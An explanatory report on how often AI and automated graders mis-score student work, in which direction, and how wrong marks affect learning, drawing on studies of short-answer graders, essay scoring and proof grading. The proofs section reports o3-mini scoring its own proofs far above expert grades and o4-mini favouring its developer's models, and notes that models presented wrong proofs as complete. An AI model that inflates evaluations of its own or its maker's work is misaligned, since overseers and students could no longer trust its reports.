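# The costs of error in AI-assisted grading: unfairly low scores, inflated scores and teachers' trust

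## What counts as an error when a computer grades written work?

Automated grading uses software to give a student's written work a score or mark it right or wrong. Work on it goes back to 1964. An early system called PEG scored essays on surface features such as length, the number of prepositions and the variation in word length (Schneider, Richner and Riser, *Towards Trustworthy AutoGrading of Short, Multi-lingual, Multi-type Answers*, 2022). Essay scorers of this kind rate the quality of writing, while short-answer graders check whether the content of a phrase or a few sentences is correct. Newer systems often do either job with a large language model, a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and responds to written instructions. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) gave 22 such models an official rubric (the written scoring criteria) and a school essay,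 and asked for a whole-number score from 1 to 6 with a reason.

Researchers at the University of Illinois built a short-answer grader that is unusually well documented in public. It was for an introductory programming course of about 600 students, who had to read a few lines of Python code and write in plain English what the code does. *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the grader as a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that here used the words and neighbouring word pairs in an answer to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers fitted the formula to earlier students' answers, which people had graded by hand.

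The course used the grader for both homework and exams. Homework was formative assessment, meaning work students do to learn from the feedback, with little or no effect on their grades. Students could try as often as they liked, with no penalty for failing. Exams were high-stakes assessment, where the score decides something that matters. If the grader wrongly rejected a homework answer, the student's points were delayed, but on an exam the student could lose them altogether unless someone caught the error. The stakes are higher still on state tests. In spring 2024, software alone scored about 72% of 9.7 million written responses in Texas's reading and language arts tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024).

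### Two errors and a threshold

To decide whether a machine's mark is an error, one compares it with a reference score, which is the score that careful human graders agree on. *Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams* (Azad, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a thorough way to set reference scores. Two members of the research team independently graded 1,140 exam answers from the Illinois course without seeing the machine's marks. Where they disagreed, they discussed the answer with a third colleague until all three agreed.

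With a reference in hand, a right-or-wrong grader can produce four outcomes. "Positive" here always means that the grader gave credit. (In cheating detection a positive is usually an accusation, so the words carry the opposite sense there.)

| | Grader gives credit | Grader withholds credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | True positive | False negative: an unfairly low score |
| **Answer is wrong** | False positive: an inflated score | True negative |

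A grader's false negative rate is the share of correct answers that it marks wrong, and its false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it marks right. Hsu and colleagues report a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 15% for the Illinois grader.

The grader often marked correct answers wrong when they contained conflicting words, such as "odd" and "even" in "Returns whether x is odd or even". It also gave credit to wrong answers, because an early "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence and a formula that looks only at neighbouring words will miss it.

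The grader gives an answer credit if its estimated probability of being correct is above a decision threshold. If a teacher lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, answers with estimates between those two numbers gain credit and no answer loses it. Correct answers in that range stop being false negatives, and wrong ones become false positives. Lowering the threshold therefore can't raise the false negative rate or lower the false positive rate. Teachers face this trade-off because, in practice, the estimates for correct and wrong answers overlap. The Illinois instructor chose to err towards false positives, a choice that rests on a view about which error does more harm.

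Giving students extra attempts has a similar effect to lowering the threshold. On the exam Azad and colleagues studied, students had three tries. From the first try to the third, the share of students with a correct answer who got credit rose from 93.2% to 97.7%. Among students who never submitted a correct answer, the share who got credit anyway rose from 14.9% to 32.9%. That is a large increase in undeserved credit for a small gain in deserved credit, and the team concluded that a single attempt with a different threshold might have struck a better balance.

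Lowering both error rates at once takes a better grader or more human work. Retraining the Illinois grader on students' real homework answers raised its accuracy from 83.4% to 88.8%. Schneider and colleagues instead added human work by setting two thresholds. The software marks answers above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a teacher marks the uncertain ones in between.

### How far to believe a single mark

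An error rate measures how often the grader mismarks answers of a given kind, such as how often it marks a correct answer wrong. But a student or teacher who sees an answer marked wrong wants to know how likely it is that the answer really was wrong. That depends on both error rates and on what share of the answers were correct.

Take 2,000 answers, of which 35% are correct, and apply the Illinois rates:

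- Of the 700 correct answers, the grader marks 90% right. That makes 630 deserved "right" marks and 70 false negatives.
- Of the 1,300 wrong answers, it marks 15% right. That makes 195 false positives and 1,105 deserved "wrong" marks.
- There are 630 + 195 = 825 "right" marks in all, and 630 / 825 = 76% of them are deserved.
- There are 70 + 1,105 = 1,175 "wrong" marks in all, and 1,105 / 1,175 = 94% of them are deserved.

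Hsu and colleagues report the same 76% and 94% for the grader's actual performance, which suggests that about 35% of the answers in their data were correct. (Students in the course believed that false negatives were far commoner than this.) In general, if p is the share of correct answers, the reliability of a "right" mark is 0.90p / (0.90p + 0.15(1 − p)), and that of a "wrong" mark is 0.85(1 − p) / (0.85(1 − p) + 0.10p). Keeping the error rates fixed and changing only p gives this:

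| Answers that are truly correct | "Right" marks that are deserved | "Wrong" marks that are deserved | All marks that are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 99% | 85.5% |
| 35% | 76% | 94% | 86.8% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% | 87.5% |
| 70% | 93% | 78% | 88.5% |
| 90% | 98% | 49% | 89.5% |

On an easy question that nine in ten students answer correctly, slightly more than half of the "wrong" marks are mistakes. On a very hard question, six in ten of the "right" marks are mistakes. Overall accuracy, the figure that developers usually advertise, is nearly the same for both questions. These figures assume that the error rates are the same on every question, which is unlikely to be exactly true because students go wrong in different ways on easy and hard questions.

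Even specialists can confuse different measures of error. Schneider and colleagues let a teacher set a minimum accuracy for the answers that the software marks correct, and treat this as equivalent to setting a maximum false positive rate. But only that accuracy depends on the share of the class's answers that are actually correct.

### Errors on a points scale

Essays usually get a score on a scale, so a grader can be wrong by a little or a lot. The signed error is the machine's score minus the reference score, so it is negative when the score is unfairly low and positive when it is inflated. The average signed error over many essays is the grader's bias. A grader that tends to score low is called severe, and one that tends to score high is called lenient.

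A computer can grade much more harshly than people do without the usual statistics showing it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on its scale of 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe averaged 189 points below. Yet all 12 had nearly the same correlation with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so taking 100 points off every essay would not change it.

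A grader can have an average error near zero and still give individual students the wrong scores, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Many graders show central tendency, which means they pull scores towards the middle, so strong work loses points and weak work gains them. Kimi-K2.6, one of the models that Rangel and Davalos tested, averaged only 0.01 points below the human raters on the 1–6 scale, but it squeezed the scores together as the other models did. Across the study, essays that humans scored 6 got an average of 4.00 from the models, and essays that humans scored 1 got an average of 2.15.

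When there is a pass mark, the size of an error matters less than whether it changes who passes. If the pass mark is 600, a machine score of 560 for an essay that deserved 600 is a false negative, even though it is off by only one 40-point step on one of ENEM's five criteria. A score of 720 for an essay that deserved 960 is off by 240 points, but the essay still passes. When Sunkavalli applied a 600-point pass mark to scores from one of the more severe models, 56% of all essays failed despite passing on the human score, and 1% passed despite failing on the human score. He then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate the model's average shortfall and added it to the machine scores. Undeserved fails dropped to 10% of all essays, and undeserved passes rose to 16%. Adding the same number of points to every essay has the same effect as lowering the pass mark, so it reduces undeserved fails at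 the expense of more undeserved passes.

Companies that sell grading software tend to quote a simpler measure, the share of scores "within one point" of the human score. In November 2026, for example, CoGrader announced that its grader for practice work on the Texas tests had scored 98.3% of 1,764 responses within one point of the human score and matched it exactly on 80.4%, according to EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader's Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026). About 316 responses were therefore off by exactly one point, and the announcement does not show how many of those scores were too high and how many too low.

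How much one point matters depends on the scale. Short answers on Texas's reading and language arts tests are worth at most one or two points. Any two scores on a one-point question are within one point of each other, and a program that gave every answer to a two-point question a 1 would never be off by more than one point. CoGrader's 99.7% for short answers, against 96.0% for essays, may partly reflect this narrow range of scores.

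Longer scales help less than one might expect, because scores cluster on a few points. Human raters gave 849 of Rangel and Davalos's 1,000 essays a 2, 3 or 4. A program that ignored the text and gave every essay a 3 would be within one point on 85% of the 1,000 and exactly right on 37%, with a bias of +0.06. The study's 18 open-weight models (those that anyone can download) were within one point on 82% to 95% of the essays and exactly right on 36% to 49%.

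Because two graders can agree by luck, researchers prefer measures that allow for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. If two graders each mark half of the answers as correct, they would be expected to agree on 50% by chance. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

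Points scales need a variant, quadratic weighted kappa, in which a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. It is calculated by dividing the average squared gap between the machine's scores and the human ones by the average squared gap expected if the same scores were paired at random, then subtracting the result from one. The program that always gives a 3 gets exactly 0. A common minimum for operational use is 0.70. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) points out that the measure is sensitive to the distribution of scores and the definition of the scale. Squaring also removes the minus sign, so the measure cannot distinguish a severe grader from a lenient one and needs to be reported with the signed error.

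### Human graders disagree too

All of these measures treat the reference score as correct, but it is only the best available estimate. In the Texas tests of spring 2024, two human raters gave the same score to between 90% and 97% of one-point short answers, depending on the question, and to between 68% and 84% of two-point answers. University marking is even less consistent. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study of UK psychology degrees in which two markers' scores for the same work correlated at only 0.47 in one compulsory unit but at 0.93 in another. Markers disagree partly because their judgements differ and partly because they make mistakes. When Schneider and colleagues checked 300 teacher-graded answers, they found two that the teacher had marked wrong even though they matched the teacher's own model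 answer exactly.

The usual test is whether the machine agrees with human graders about as well as they agree with each other. In the 2020 Illinois exam study, the two experienced graders agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.83 before any discussion, and the machine agreed with their reconciled score at a kappa of 0.74.

That comparison probably makes the machine look better than it is. Its accuracy of 89% and kappa of 0.74 imply chance agreement of a little under 60%. If chance agreement was the same for the two humans, they disagreed on about 7% of answers. Each answer is either right or wrong, so when two graders disagree, one of them must match the final reference. On average, then, each human departed from the reference on about 3.5% of answers, against 11% for the machine. This is a rough estimate, and it applies to expert graders working carefully. Hsu and colleagues note that the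 Illinois grader made about as many mistakes as teaching assistants of average experience, and fewer than inexperienced ones.

Graders with the same level of agreement can also differ in fairness. On four sets of English-language school essays, Sunkavalli found that the two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range or less, so their disagreements largely evened out. The language models' average scores on the same essays were spread over 15% to 33% of the range. A student who gets a slightly harsh human rater on one essay may get a generous one on the next, but a severe program will be severe on every essay it grades.

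Imperfect human scores can even make a machine appear wrong when it isn't. Some essays get top scores because a rater was generous that day, and any fair second reading will tend to put them lower. A machine that scored them lower would then seem to underrate the best work. Sunkavalli tested for this by sorting essays on one human rater's score and comparing the models' scores with the other rater's. Central tendency (scoring too close to the middle) remained on two of the four sets of essays, disappeared on one and reversed on the last. Rangel and Davalos did not make this check for their averages of 4.00 for the best essays and 2.15 for the weakest, so part of that gap may come from the human scores.

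## How often do current graders err, in which direction, and whose work is affected?

Graders built on large language models come close to human markers on short questions with known answers, but they do much worse on essays, where they usually score weak work too high and strong work too low. Whether their marks are too high or too low on average depends heavily on the model, the instructions and the task, so there is no single error rate.

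### University essays

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026 by a team led from the University of Cambridge, tested three models on real degree work. At three UK universities, 125 psychology students volunteered 761 essays that already had official marks. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the essays on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The team tried 27 prompts on each model, varying how much of the rubric the prompts included, whether they described the usual spread of marks, and how they told the model to arrive at a mark. The team chose the best prompt for each model on 153 of the essays, then combined the three models' marks into a weighted average.

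| University | Essays | Same degree class as the human mark | Average gap in marks | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

Given five possible classes, from First to Fail, the combined grader chose the same class as the human markers for about 44% of all 761 essays. That figure slightly overstates the agreement because it includes the 153 essays the team used to choose its prompts.

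The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that the researchers suspect the universities differ because their ranges of marks differ. The range was narrowest at Cambridge, where students wrote all the essays in exam halls, and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, where all were coursework. If most essays belong in one or two classes, a grader that gives everyone a middling mark will often be right. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because a narrow range of marks normally lowers correlations, yet Cambridge had the highest kappa and the highest rank correlation of the three.

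All three models showed central tendency. On average, they gave several points less than people did to essays that people had marked at 75, and several points more to essays marked at 50. The models' and people's marks matched on average somewhere between the upper 50s and low 60s. Some prompts explicitly told the models to counteract the problem, but it persisted even with the best-performing prompts. Averaging the models' marks didn't help either, because they all erred in the same direction.

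The models spread their marks less widely than people did, scoring from 0.47 (Gemini at Cambridge) to 0.82 (Claude at Nottingham) on a measure where 1.0 means an equal spread. Even an error-free marker would score below 1.0, because random errors widen the spread of human marks. If two human markers' scores correlate at 0.6, the standard deviation of an error-free marker's scores would be about 0.77 times theirs (the square root of 0.6). Random errors in the human marks could therefore explain Claude's 0.82, but Gemini's 0.47 is hard to explain that way.

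The models' marks also rose with an essay's length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and use of linking words, while human marks had almost no relationship with any of these. The correlations were mostly small, and the strongest for the combined grader was with range of vocabulary. They don't establish that padding an essay would raise its mark.

When models re-scored 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave the same mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. A student who got an unfair mark from one of these models would probably get it again if the same model re-marked the essay.

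OpRaise also showed example comments to 25 staff and students in focus groups. The participants struggled to tell human comments from AI ones. Once they knew the source, they disagreed about which were better. Some liked the AI's longer, more detailed comments, while others thought the length might put them off. The participants discussed the comments but didn't rate them before and after learning the source, so the focus groups don't establish that approval fell.

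A smaller study shows how large the errors on individual essays can be when the average looks tolerable. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria, using GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.1 Instant. They ran each model in four ways: with only the rubric, with only the rubric but all the essays in one long chat, with some human marks added, and with human marks and feedback added.

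Human markers had given these essays an average of 66.1. The models' averages ranged from 3.6 points below that to 7.3 above. The gaps were much larger on individual essays, with overall marks up to 24 points below the human mark or 21 above it. They were larger still on single criteria. GPT-4o's average mark for content was 16.1 points above the human average in one set-up, and the largest gap on any one essay was 40 points, for organisation.

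The models gave good and bad essays nearly the same scores. By the researchers' fitted estimates, a model would give about 66 to an essay that a person marked at 50, and about 67 to one that a person marked at 80.

Errors in the human marks may explain some of this flattening, since only one academic marked each essay and the researchers deliberately included essays with unusually high and low marks. But even if half of the variation in the human marks were random error, a fair marker would still score the two essays about 15 points apart, compared with one point for the models.

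Models can also be far too harsh on essays. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on 55 scripts of five short physics essays each, some written by students and the rest by AI. Without a mark scheme, the models gave an average mark of about 52, a Lower Second in the UK, while human markers gave 66, an Upper Second. Grok's marks differed from the human marks by an average of 9.6 points, and Gemini's by 25.1.

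The researchers then gave the models the mark scheme and five marked scripts as examples. This brought the models' average to within 2.3 points of the human average, but their ranking of the scripts still had almost nothing in common with the human ranking. Five people had marked every script, and the average correlation between pairs of markers was only 0.05. That is too little agreement to show whether the models ranked the scripts well or badly.

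### Short answers and homework

AI graders are more accurate when the question has a definite answer. Yeadon and colleagues also used 1,151 physics questions from school exams and textbooks, most of them worth one or two marks. Models given the official solution had an average error of between 6.5% and 11.2% of the available marks, depending on the model. Individual human markers differed from the majority view of three markers by 5.1%, although each marker's own vote counted towards that majority. On 771 longer university exam questions, which the models marked without a solution, the average error was 20% to 25%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers to both sets, and the researchers expect graders to do somewhat worse on real students' work.

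*Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (Poličar, Curk and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging results for real students, from a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana in 2024/25. The course had over 100 students and 36 written questions, and the grader had to decide whether each answer met between one and four criteria. The researchers compared six models with teaching assistants on 670 answers. GPT-4o, Nvidia's Nemotron 70B and three larger versions of Meta's Llama 3 matched the assistants' decisions on 85% to 90% of criteria. The smallest Llama matched them on 75%, and on hard questions it gave too much credit to about 45% of answers and too little to about 5%.

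These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the models grade. The course staff had used the same pool of answers to refine the rubrics and to supply the graded examples in the prompts. Students also averaged over 90% on more than half of the questions, so a grader that approved nearly everything would usually have been right on those.

Models could also match people in grading 631 German-language answers by economics and medical students. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with 523 prompt configurations. When they replaced one human rater with the best combination of model and prompt, agreement among the raters held steady or improved on 91 of 103 criteria. A school has to choose its model and prompt before it sees such results, so it should expect to do somewhat worse.

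In *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models*, Ting and O'Briain (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade four astronomy homework assignments, mostly coding, from ten final-year students. Both models gave most students lower scores than the human graders did, even though the prompt told them to start from full marks and be generous with partial credit. One student got all the numbers right but lost half the marks for leaving out the derivation the question had asked for.

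The models also spread these students' scores further apart than the human graders did. When the human graders scored one student a point below another, Claude typically scored that student about 1.6 points below.

Ting and O'Briain compared the written comments question by question and concluded that the human graders had mostly missed real mistakes, such as transposed matrices. This is plausible, because the human graders were undergraduates who had only recently taken the course. If Ting and O'Briain are right, many of the apparent false negatives were really inflated human scores. But the evidence is thin, since it rests on 40 assignment scores and on their own judgement of a grader they had built. They also found that Gemini took marks off for harmless choices in how students drew their charts.

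### Mathematical proofs

AI graders in these studies inflated scores most when marking proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-writing contest for the country's best school mathematicians. Experts with olympiad experience graded the attempts, and then three models graded them using a marking scheme and a correct solution.

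The experts gave the eleven models' proofs an average of 4.6 points out of 42, while o4-mini gave 9.4, Claude 3.7 gave 17.5 and o3-mini gave 18.7. The often-quoted 22-fold inflation comes from o3-mini's grading of its own proofs, to which the experts gave 0.9 points and o3-mini gave 19.5. The ratio is large partly because 0.9 is small, but the difference is still 44% of the available marks. Even o4-mini, the closest of the three to the experts, gave one model's proofs 12.8 points where the experts gave 1.2. It also gave answers from models made by OpenAI, its own developer, about 41% more points than the experts' grades would justify.

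Student proofs may be easier to grade than the models' proofs. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, whereas the models almost always presented their wrong proofs as complete. A grader that looks for signs of a finished proof will tend to accept these wrong proofs as correct.

Models are similarly lenient when they check other models' work outside mathematics. AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* that most of the model checkers it tested approved nearly everything, right or wrong. Their overall accuracy can still look high because most items in a typical dataset are right. To correct for this, the centre treats an item as suspect if even a few of several checkers reject it.

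### Comparing essays instead of scoring them

No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments for schools, has largely stopped asking AI models for scores. It first had a model mark each piece of writing separately, but its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that this didn't work well. The company now shows the model two pieces and asks which is better. Its *Can you find the AI howler?* explains that the company combines thousands of these comparisons into a single scale, then has teachers judge some pairs as a check. After a project with 5,251 Year 7 pupils (aged 11 to 12) in 44 schools, the company concluded that AI was a viable alternative for many kinds of school assessment.

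*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) reports that AI and human judges agree 82% to 83% of the time. Two human judges agree about 85% of the time, so this is a good result. However, Christodoulou and Wheadon are the director of education and chief executive of the company that sells the service, and such percentages depend on how different the paired pieces are.

Paired comparison has an advantage over scoring because a judge who must prefer one of two pieces can't be severe or lenient to both. But comparisons only rank the pieces. Someone still has to set the pass mark, and an error there would affect every pupil near it.

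### Why the direction changes

Instructions can shift a grader from harsh to generous without making it more accurate. In tests by Poličar and colleagues, models given only the rubric graded more strictly than the teaching assistants, while models given only graded examples graded more leniently. Models given both fell in between, and accuracy hardly changed across the three setups.

The effect of an instruction also depends on the model. In the physics study, adding the mark scheme reduced GPT-5.2's average error on essays from 11.0 points to 8.7 but increased Grok's from 9.6 to 14.5.

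The way a teacher submits the essays can also affect their scores. GPT-5.1 marked the bioscience essays 3.6 points below the human average when it had only the rubric, and 7.3 points above it when the essays followed one another in a single chat. Kay and colleagues suspect that its marks drifted upwards as the chat went on, but they didn't test this. Because scores can shift this much, any rule for choosing which ones a teacher reviews needs re-testing whenever the prompt changes.

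Local marking customs probably also play a part. UK markers rarely give an essay less than 30 or more than 70, so 66 is an ordinary mark. A model that doesn't account for this may score ordinary work nearer the middle of the scale. That would explain why a few marked examples corrected the average in the physics study when the mark scheme alone barely moved it. It can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o came within about a point of the human average on the bioscience essays without any examples.

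The quality of the work also limits which errors are possible, since a grader can't inflate a perfect answer or mark down a worthless one. Nearly all of the olympiad proofs were bad, so almost any mistake in grading them had to raise their scores. The bioinformatics results fit this pattern. Most models were more generous than the assistants on the hard questions, where students averaged 40%, and slightly stricter on the medium ones, where they averaged 81%. A model that looks lenient with one class may therefore look severe with a stronger one, even if it grades both the same way.

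Newer models aren't necessarily better markers. GPT-5.1 was less consistent than GPT-4o when it marked the same bioscience essays repeatedly, and the central tendency in the OpRaise study persisted in models that were current in April 2026. The commercial models named in these studies all date from that spring or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the error rates here may not hold for the graders that schools now use.

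### Whose work is mis-scored?

Central tendency distorts the highest and lowest marks most. OpRaise warns that the models are least accurate at the boundaries that matter most, between a First and an Upper Second and between a pass and a fail. But the boundary between a Lower and an Upper Second, at 60, is close to the mark where the models' average error was zero. Students near that boundary can still get the wrong class, but the errors should fall more evenly in both directions.

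Students who give unusual but valid answers are also at risk. The best evidence is indirect. Yeadon and colleagues gave the models a deliberately wrong answer key, for example with a sign reversed or a number ten times too large. On 652 answers that had earned full marks from human graders, the models took off between 29% and 60% of the marks on average, compared with about 4% to 12% with the right key or none. The prompt told the models to be strict about what earned credit, which may have increased the deductions. Still, their grades evidently depended more on the key than on whether the physics was correct. A student whose correct answer differs in form from the key faces a milder version of the same problem.

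Accuracy in the bioinformatics course also fell as questions got harder. Poličar and colleagues think this is because students answered the hard questions in ways that no one writing a rubric could foresee. They also found that the models unpredictably applied the wording of criteria too strictly.

Pupils with poor handwriting may get a fairer result from AI than from human judges. When Christodoulou and Wheadon examined the largest disagreements between their AI and human judges, they found that human mistakes caused most of them, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

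The sensitivity to vocabulary and sentence structure means that someone writing in a second language, with good ideas but plain English, could lose marks that a human reader would have given. But central tendency raises the marks of any student whose work is below average, so the net effect isn't obvious and needs to be measured. OpRaise didn't compare errors between groups of students, but it infers that AI marking may affect some groups more than others and advises universities to check that they are meeting their duties under equality law.

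Some direct evidence comes from an older kind of software. Baumartz and colleagues cite a recent study of a grader for scientific arguments that used several machine-learning methods but no large language model. The grader gave lower ratings to English learners, and they call this bias. A lower average doesn't establish bias, because the groups' work may differ in quality. Testing for bias requires comparing English learners with other students whose work has the same reference score.

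None of the results above gives separate error rates for second-language writers or for people who write in a dialect, and most of the samples would be too small to provide them. If a grader wrongly rejected 10% of correct answers from one group and 15% from another, researchers would need about 680 correct answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

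## What do wrong marks do to learning?

A wrong mark on homework can mislead students about what they know, even if it loses them no points. For *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (2023), Li, Hsu and colleagues gave students from the Illinois programming course practice questions with deliberate grading errors, then tested them on slightly altered versions. Students who got inflated marks were less likely to answer correctly later, both in interviews and in an online survey. Unfairly low marks were at least as harmful in the survey but did no detectable harm in the interviews.

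### An experiment with deliberate grading errors

The researchers recruited volunteers in November 2021, when students already knew the course's grader well. They analysed 29 video interviews and 36 survey responses, after exclusions for reasons such as failed attention checks. Both groups explained short pieces of Python code in plain English, as they did in the course. After each answer, the student saw whether it was marked right or wrong, along with some model answers and a diagram explaining the code. The model answers appeared whatever the mark, so a student whose wrong answer was marked right could have spotted the mistake by reading them.

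Interviewees answered eight practice questions. The course's usual grader marked four of them. For the other four, the software marked two right and two wrong, whatever the student wrote. Survey takers had the same four questions with fixed marks but only two normally graded ones. The researchers didn't tell anyone about the fixed marks until the end.

Students then answered altered versions of the same questions without any feedback, for a bonus of 25 cents per correct answer. Most alterations reversed an operator, for example by changing "<" to ">". A student who understood the original code could explain the new version, but one who had memorised the model answer would get it wrong.

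Researchers can't make a student write a wrong answer, so this wasn't a fully randomised experiment. Instead, Li and colleagues compared wrong answers that got a "right" mark with wrong answers that got a "wrong" mark, and did the same for correct answers. Their statistical model adjusted for the student, the question, the order of the questions and the student's confidence. It gave these estimates of the chance of a correct answer on the altered question, with the number of practice answers in brackets:

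| Practice answer and mark | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, "wrong" mark | 40.3% (94) | 37.2% (88) |
| Wrong answer, "right" mark (inflated) | 28.8% (50) | 16.3% (52) |
| Correct answer, "right" mark | 67.1% (51) | 67.0% (57) |
| Correct answer, "wrong" mark (unfairly low) | 61.7% (37) | 36.3% (19) |

The small drop after unfairly low marks in the interviews was not statistically significant. The other three drops were, but the evidence for some is stronger than for others. In the survey, students answered the altered question correctly after 5 of 52 inflated marks and after 28 of 88 deserved "wrong" marks, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. In the interviews, the counts were 14 of 50 and 35 of 94. Chance could easily produce that gap, so the significant result there depends on the statistical model's adjustments and assumptions.

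In the survey, students got 6 of 19 altered questions right after unfairly low marks, compared with 44 of 57 after deserved "right" marks. The gap is large enough that the effect is probably real, but 19 answers are too few to estimate its size.

The fixed marks also seem to have been tied to particular questions. If the two questions that the software always marked as correct were unusually hard, inflated marks would look more harmful than they are. Adjusting for the question should remove much of this bias, but may not remove all of it with only six or eight questions.

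### Why inflated marks held students back

Students with inflated marks spent less time on the feedback than students whose wrong answers were marked wrong, by about 20% in the interviews and 32% in the survey. In the survey, the median time on the feedback for an inflated mark was under seven seconds. Many interviewees said they also skipped or skimmed homework feedback once they saw they were right. One read the model answers during the interview and found a mistake, but said the reaction would otherwise have been "Okay, sweet, I'm right."

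Students who spent less time on the feedback were less likely to realise that their answer was wrong. But reading time was only part of the explanation, because students with inflated marks were still much less likely to admit a mistake when the researchers held it constant. Some interviewees read the model answers and decided that their own wrong answer was "similar". Overall, the researchers estimated from their model that an inflated mark cut the chance of a student recognising a wrong answer from 73% to 37% in the interviews and from 75% to 20% in the survey.

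The survey figures probably exaggerate this effect. Survey takers could press a button to report a grading mistake, and the researchers counted anyone who didn't press it as agreeing with the mark. A student who ignored the button would therefore seem to recognise every wrong answer marked wrong and miss every wrong answer marked right. The researchers left 17 of the 36 survey takers out of this part of the analysis because they said they had noticed mistakes without reporting them. The fall from 73% to 37% is better evidence because the interviewers asked each student directly.

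Students who noticed that a mark was inflated did better later on the altered question. Their odds of answering it correctly were 2.7 times as high as other students' in the interviews and 3.5 times as high in the survey. This may be partly because students who notice mistakes understand more to begin with, although the researchers adjusted for expected grades and several other traits. Reading time made no further difference once they had accounted for noticing.

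Students who believed their wrong answer was right also did worse later if the grader had given them an inflated mark than if it had marked the answer wrong. Perhaps students who dispute a mark at least remember the disagreement.

Of the incorrect answers students gave after an inflated mark, 60% repeated the original mistake or added new ones, 26% fixed only some of the problems, and 14% would have been correct for the original question. Students in the last group may have memorised a model answer or missed the change in the code.

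In Li and colleagues' survey, inflated marks cut the chance of a later correct answer from 45% to 19% for students who expected an A, and from 24% to 11% for the rest. The researchers, who had expected weaker students to suffer most, describe this as slightly greater harm to stronger students. That is true in percentage points, but the proportional falls are nearly the same (58% and 54%), so the evidence that stronger students are more vulnerable is weak.

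In the survey, stronger students had an estimated 18% chance of noticing an inflated mark, compared with 28% for the others. The researchers suspect that stronger students were more confident in their answers and so more willing to believe a "right" mark. Weaker students, however, were less likely to learn from a mistake even when they noticed it. One interviewee, who got every question wrong, could see that the model answers were different but understood them only "a little bit".

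### What students took from unfairly low marks

Unfairly low marks made students spend more time on the feedback, by 34% in the interviews and 133% in the survey. They also led some students to conclude that a correct answer was wrong. But neither effect explains the worse results in the survey. The estimated harm there was almost the same for students who believed the mark and students who didn't. (A caption in the paper says that only students who missed the error suffered, but the estimates next to it don't support this.)

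Across both settings, students gave 23 wrong answers after unfairly low marks, and 22 of these showed a correct understanding of the code. Usually, the students had reworded their explanation and made it too vague to earn credit. One interviewee decided after an unfair mark that the phrase "from list x" was unnecessary. The course required that kind of detail, and the student later lost credit for leaving it out.

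Much of the survey's drop from 67% to 36% therefore came from students who could still read the code but explained it less well. That loss matters in a course that grades explanations, but it is probably easier to repair than a misunderstanding of how the code works. The loss is also why the researchers advise instructors to focus on reducing inflated marks when the goal is learning.

Li and colleagues think that reflection protected the interviewees. After each practice question, the interviewer asked them whether they thought their answer was right, why, and how they had used the feedback. A student who has to defend a correct answer may realise that there was nothing wrong with it, or that only the wording was in doubt. Interviewees also spent longer on the feedback, with a median of 31 seconds after an unfairly low mark, compared with 14 seconds in the survey.

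This explanation is plausible but untested. The interviewees had volunteered for sessions that averaged 80 minutes, and they worked while a researcher watched, which may have made them more careful throughout. A direct test would randomly assign students either to explain their answers or to move on.

### Revising an essay after wrong feedback

Unlike the Illinois students, the younger students studied by Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues (2024) in *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives* could revise their work. These eighth-graders at American public schools experimented with a simulated roller coaster, then wrote essays explaining how height, mass and energy were related. Software called PyrEval checked each essay for six key ideas and gave the student a chart with a green tick beside each idea it had detected and an orange question mark beside each of the others. The students then revised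 their essays.

The researchers checked all 360 of PyrEval's judgements on the first drafts of 60 students who had also submitted a revision. They found 91 errors, of which 67 were false positives (PyrEval ticked an idea that was missing) and 24 were false negatives (it failed to detect an idea that was there). By their counts, PyrEval ticked 45% of the missing ideas and failed to detect 11% of those present.

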